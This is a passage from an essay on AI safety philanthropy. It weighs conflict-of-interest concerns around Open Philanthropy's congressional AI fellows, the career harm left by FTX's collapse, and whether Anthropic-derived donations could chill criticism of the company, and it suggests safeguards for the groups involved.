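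The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can backfire, because frightened people may join the race to build AI or found new companies such as OpenAI. The essay accepts some of this but answers that AI safety advocates now have clear proposals.

### The backlash over AI staff in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in important congressional offices. The article suggested that this network was drawing Congress's attention away from AI's present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and might benefit AI companies.

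The facts about money, placements and links to companies remain well supported. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president.

Whether these links shaped policy for the companies' benefit is much less certain. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would protect the leading companies from competition. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that it would burden those companies most, though many experts disagreed. Altman had supported licensing, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had opposed it that June, saying it "looks like picking winners". Congress never introduced licensing, so nobody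 found out who would have gained. Levine also said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic.

There is also little evidence that the fellows crowded out work on present harms. Politico itself reported that some worked mainly on other subjects. Biden's executive order, signed 17 days after the article appeared, covered discrimination and privacy as well as safety tests. The headline's claim that the network "took over Washington" was an exaggeration.

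The critics had a stronger case about how the fellowship chose people and disclosed its funding. Horizon and Open Philanthropy said they did not screen candidates for their beliefs about long-term risks. But in August 2022 Open Philanthropy had written that the programme would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said it valued ideological diversity. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight thought fellows should not work on issues where their funder had a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was behind the fellows. These standards are reasonable, since AI safety groups would surely object if Nvidia paid the salaries of aides writing chip export rules.

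Later versions of the story were harsher. Four days after Politico's article, Fortune (2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence across Washington", although much of the article's information came from Horizon's public website. The Washington Examiner repeated the conflict-of-interest charge two years later. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* describes how supporters of faster AI development tried to persuade journalists that Democratic officials and aides were being influenced, sometimes unwittingly, by AI sceptics. Semafor's summary of the 2023 story mentions fellows only in Democratic offices, though two of the three senators helping Schumer, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, were Republicans.

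The programme kept growing despite the backlash. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable profile written for donors, reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. That doesn't show whether Republican offices became less willing to take fellows, or whether officials trusted fellows' advice less. A similar programme could reduce the risk by naming the original donor on every fellow's public profile and not assigning fellows to bills in which that donor has a stake. These steps are much easier to take before a policy window opens than after a hostile article appears.

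### People who changed careers for money that disappeared

Fast growth can also hurt the people a field recruits. When the FTX Future Fund began offering large grants, some people left secure jobs to start AI safety organisations. FTX collapsed a few months later. Funding fell back to roughly its earlier level, but more people were now competing for it, so grants were harder to get than before FTX arrived. Nobody seems to have counted the people affected, though one participant in an online discussion tentatively guessed that there might have been hundreds.

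The same thing could happen with money from Anthropic's staff and founders. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that non-profits are preparing to grow, though they don't expect the money at once. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. But people may not give what they intend to. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes.

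A fall in Anthropic's share price could leave charities short, even though Anthropic is a very different company from FTX, whose founder committed fraud. A group can protect its recruits by hiring only with money it has already received. If an analyst costs $140,000 a year, $1.12 million could employ eight for one year or four for two. If the policy window closes after ten months, the eight will soon be looking for jobs, while the four can spend another year preparing for the next window. A funder could also set aside $70,000 for each new analyst, enough for six months' notice if its plans change. This is one of the better uses of a reserve, because it makes people more willing to leave a secure job when a field needs them.

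### Would Anthropic's money silence its critics?

Groups funded by wealth from Anthropic might be less free to criticise the company, even if nobody threatened them. Donors tend to support work they agree with, and many of Anthropic's employees presumably think the company does more good than harm. A group that wants to stop Anthropic from building more powerful models would probably raise less from them than one that helps the company test those models. The groups' managers would notice this and might gradually choose subjects less likely to put donors off.

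This is mostly conjecture, though it fits what researchers know about charities. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell University, says in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that they "tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is". A commenter on the forum thread *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* cites a more specific claim by the activist Holly Elmore, who wrote that many institutions in the effective altruism movement did not want to fund public campaigns for an AI pause because they might lose influence with AI companies. If true, that would be a direct example of the problem, but it is one activist's account of other people's motives.

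In September 2026 the newsletter writer Kevin Bass made a much stronger accusation in a post that drew nearly 5 million views. He claimed that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ultimately depended on Moskovitz's Anthropic shares and gave the company suspiciously favourable reviews. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered the accusation without checking whether it was true. The article cites Forbes' reporting that Moskovitz and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit in early 2025. Forbes later put the stake at up to 0.8 per cent of the company, which would have been worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation.

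METR says it refuses money from AI companies, although they let it use their models for free. Moskovitz says his foundation holds all his Anthropic shares and that he doesn't benefit from them personally. That answers the charge of greed and is consistent with his 2023 promise to give away any returns. It doesn't fully remove the conflict of interest, because the foundation has more to give when Anthropic does well. But Bass's claim that METR changed a finding remains unproven, since a possible motive is not evidence that it did.

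People in the field still criticise Anthropic openly. In the week of its stock market debut, safety advocates published a letter condemning its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned in September, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, criticised the company's leaked draft of an AI bill and covered METR's questions about the method behind one of its risk reports. These examples are good evidence that critics were free to speak in 2026, but weaker evidence about 2028, because most employees had not yet been able to give away the bulk of their shares.

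The source of the money also matters. Anthropic will wholly own its Public Benefit Fund, so the company will control the fund's decisions, and the fund won't have to publish tax returns as a foundation must. Anthropic has said the fund's shares will not be used for lobbying or political giving. Donations from Anthropic's 5,300 employees raise less concern, because each employee can choose where to give, and some may well support the company's critics. Donations from a former employee who has sold all her shares raise even less.

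Researchers could test this fear over the next few years by tracking what fraction of AI safety funding comes from Anthropic stock, and whether groups that call for binding limits on the company grow more slowly than other groups. Slower growth would be some evidence for the fear but not conclusive, since donors might have other reasons to think those groups are less effective.

In the meantime, a group could limit how much it takes from people with a stake in any one AI company. If it set the limit at a quarter of its budget, it would need $3 from elsewhere for every $1 of Anthropic money, so it would grow more slowly during a policy window. The slower growth is worth it for a group that audits AI companies, because its findings are of little use if nobody trusts them. A group that works on counting nuclear warheads has much less reason to turn the money down.
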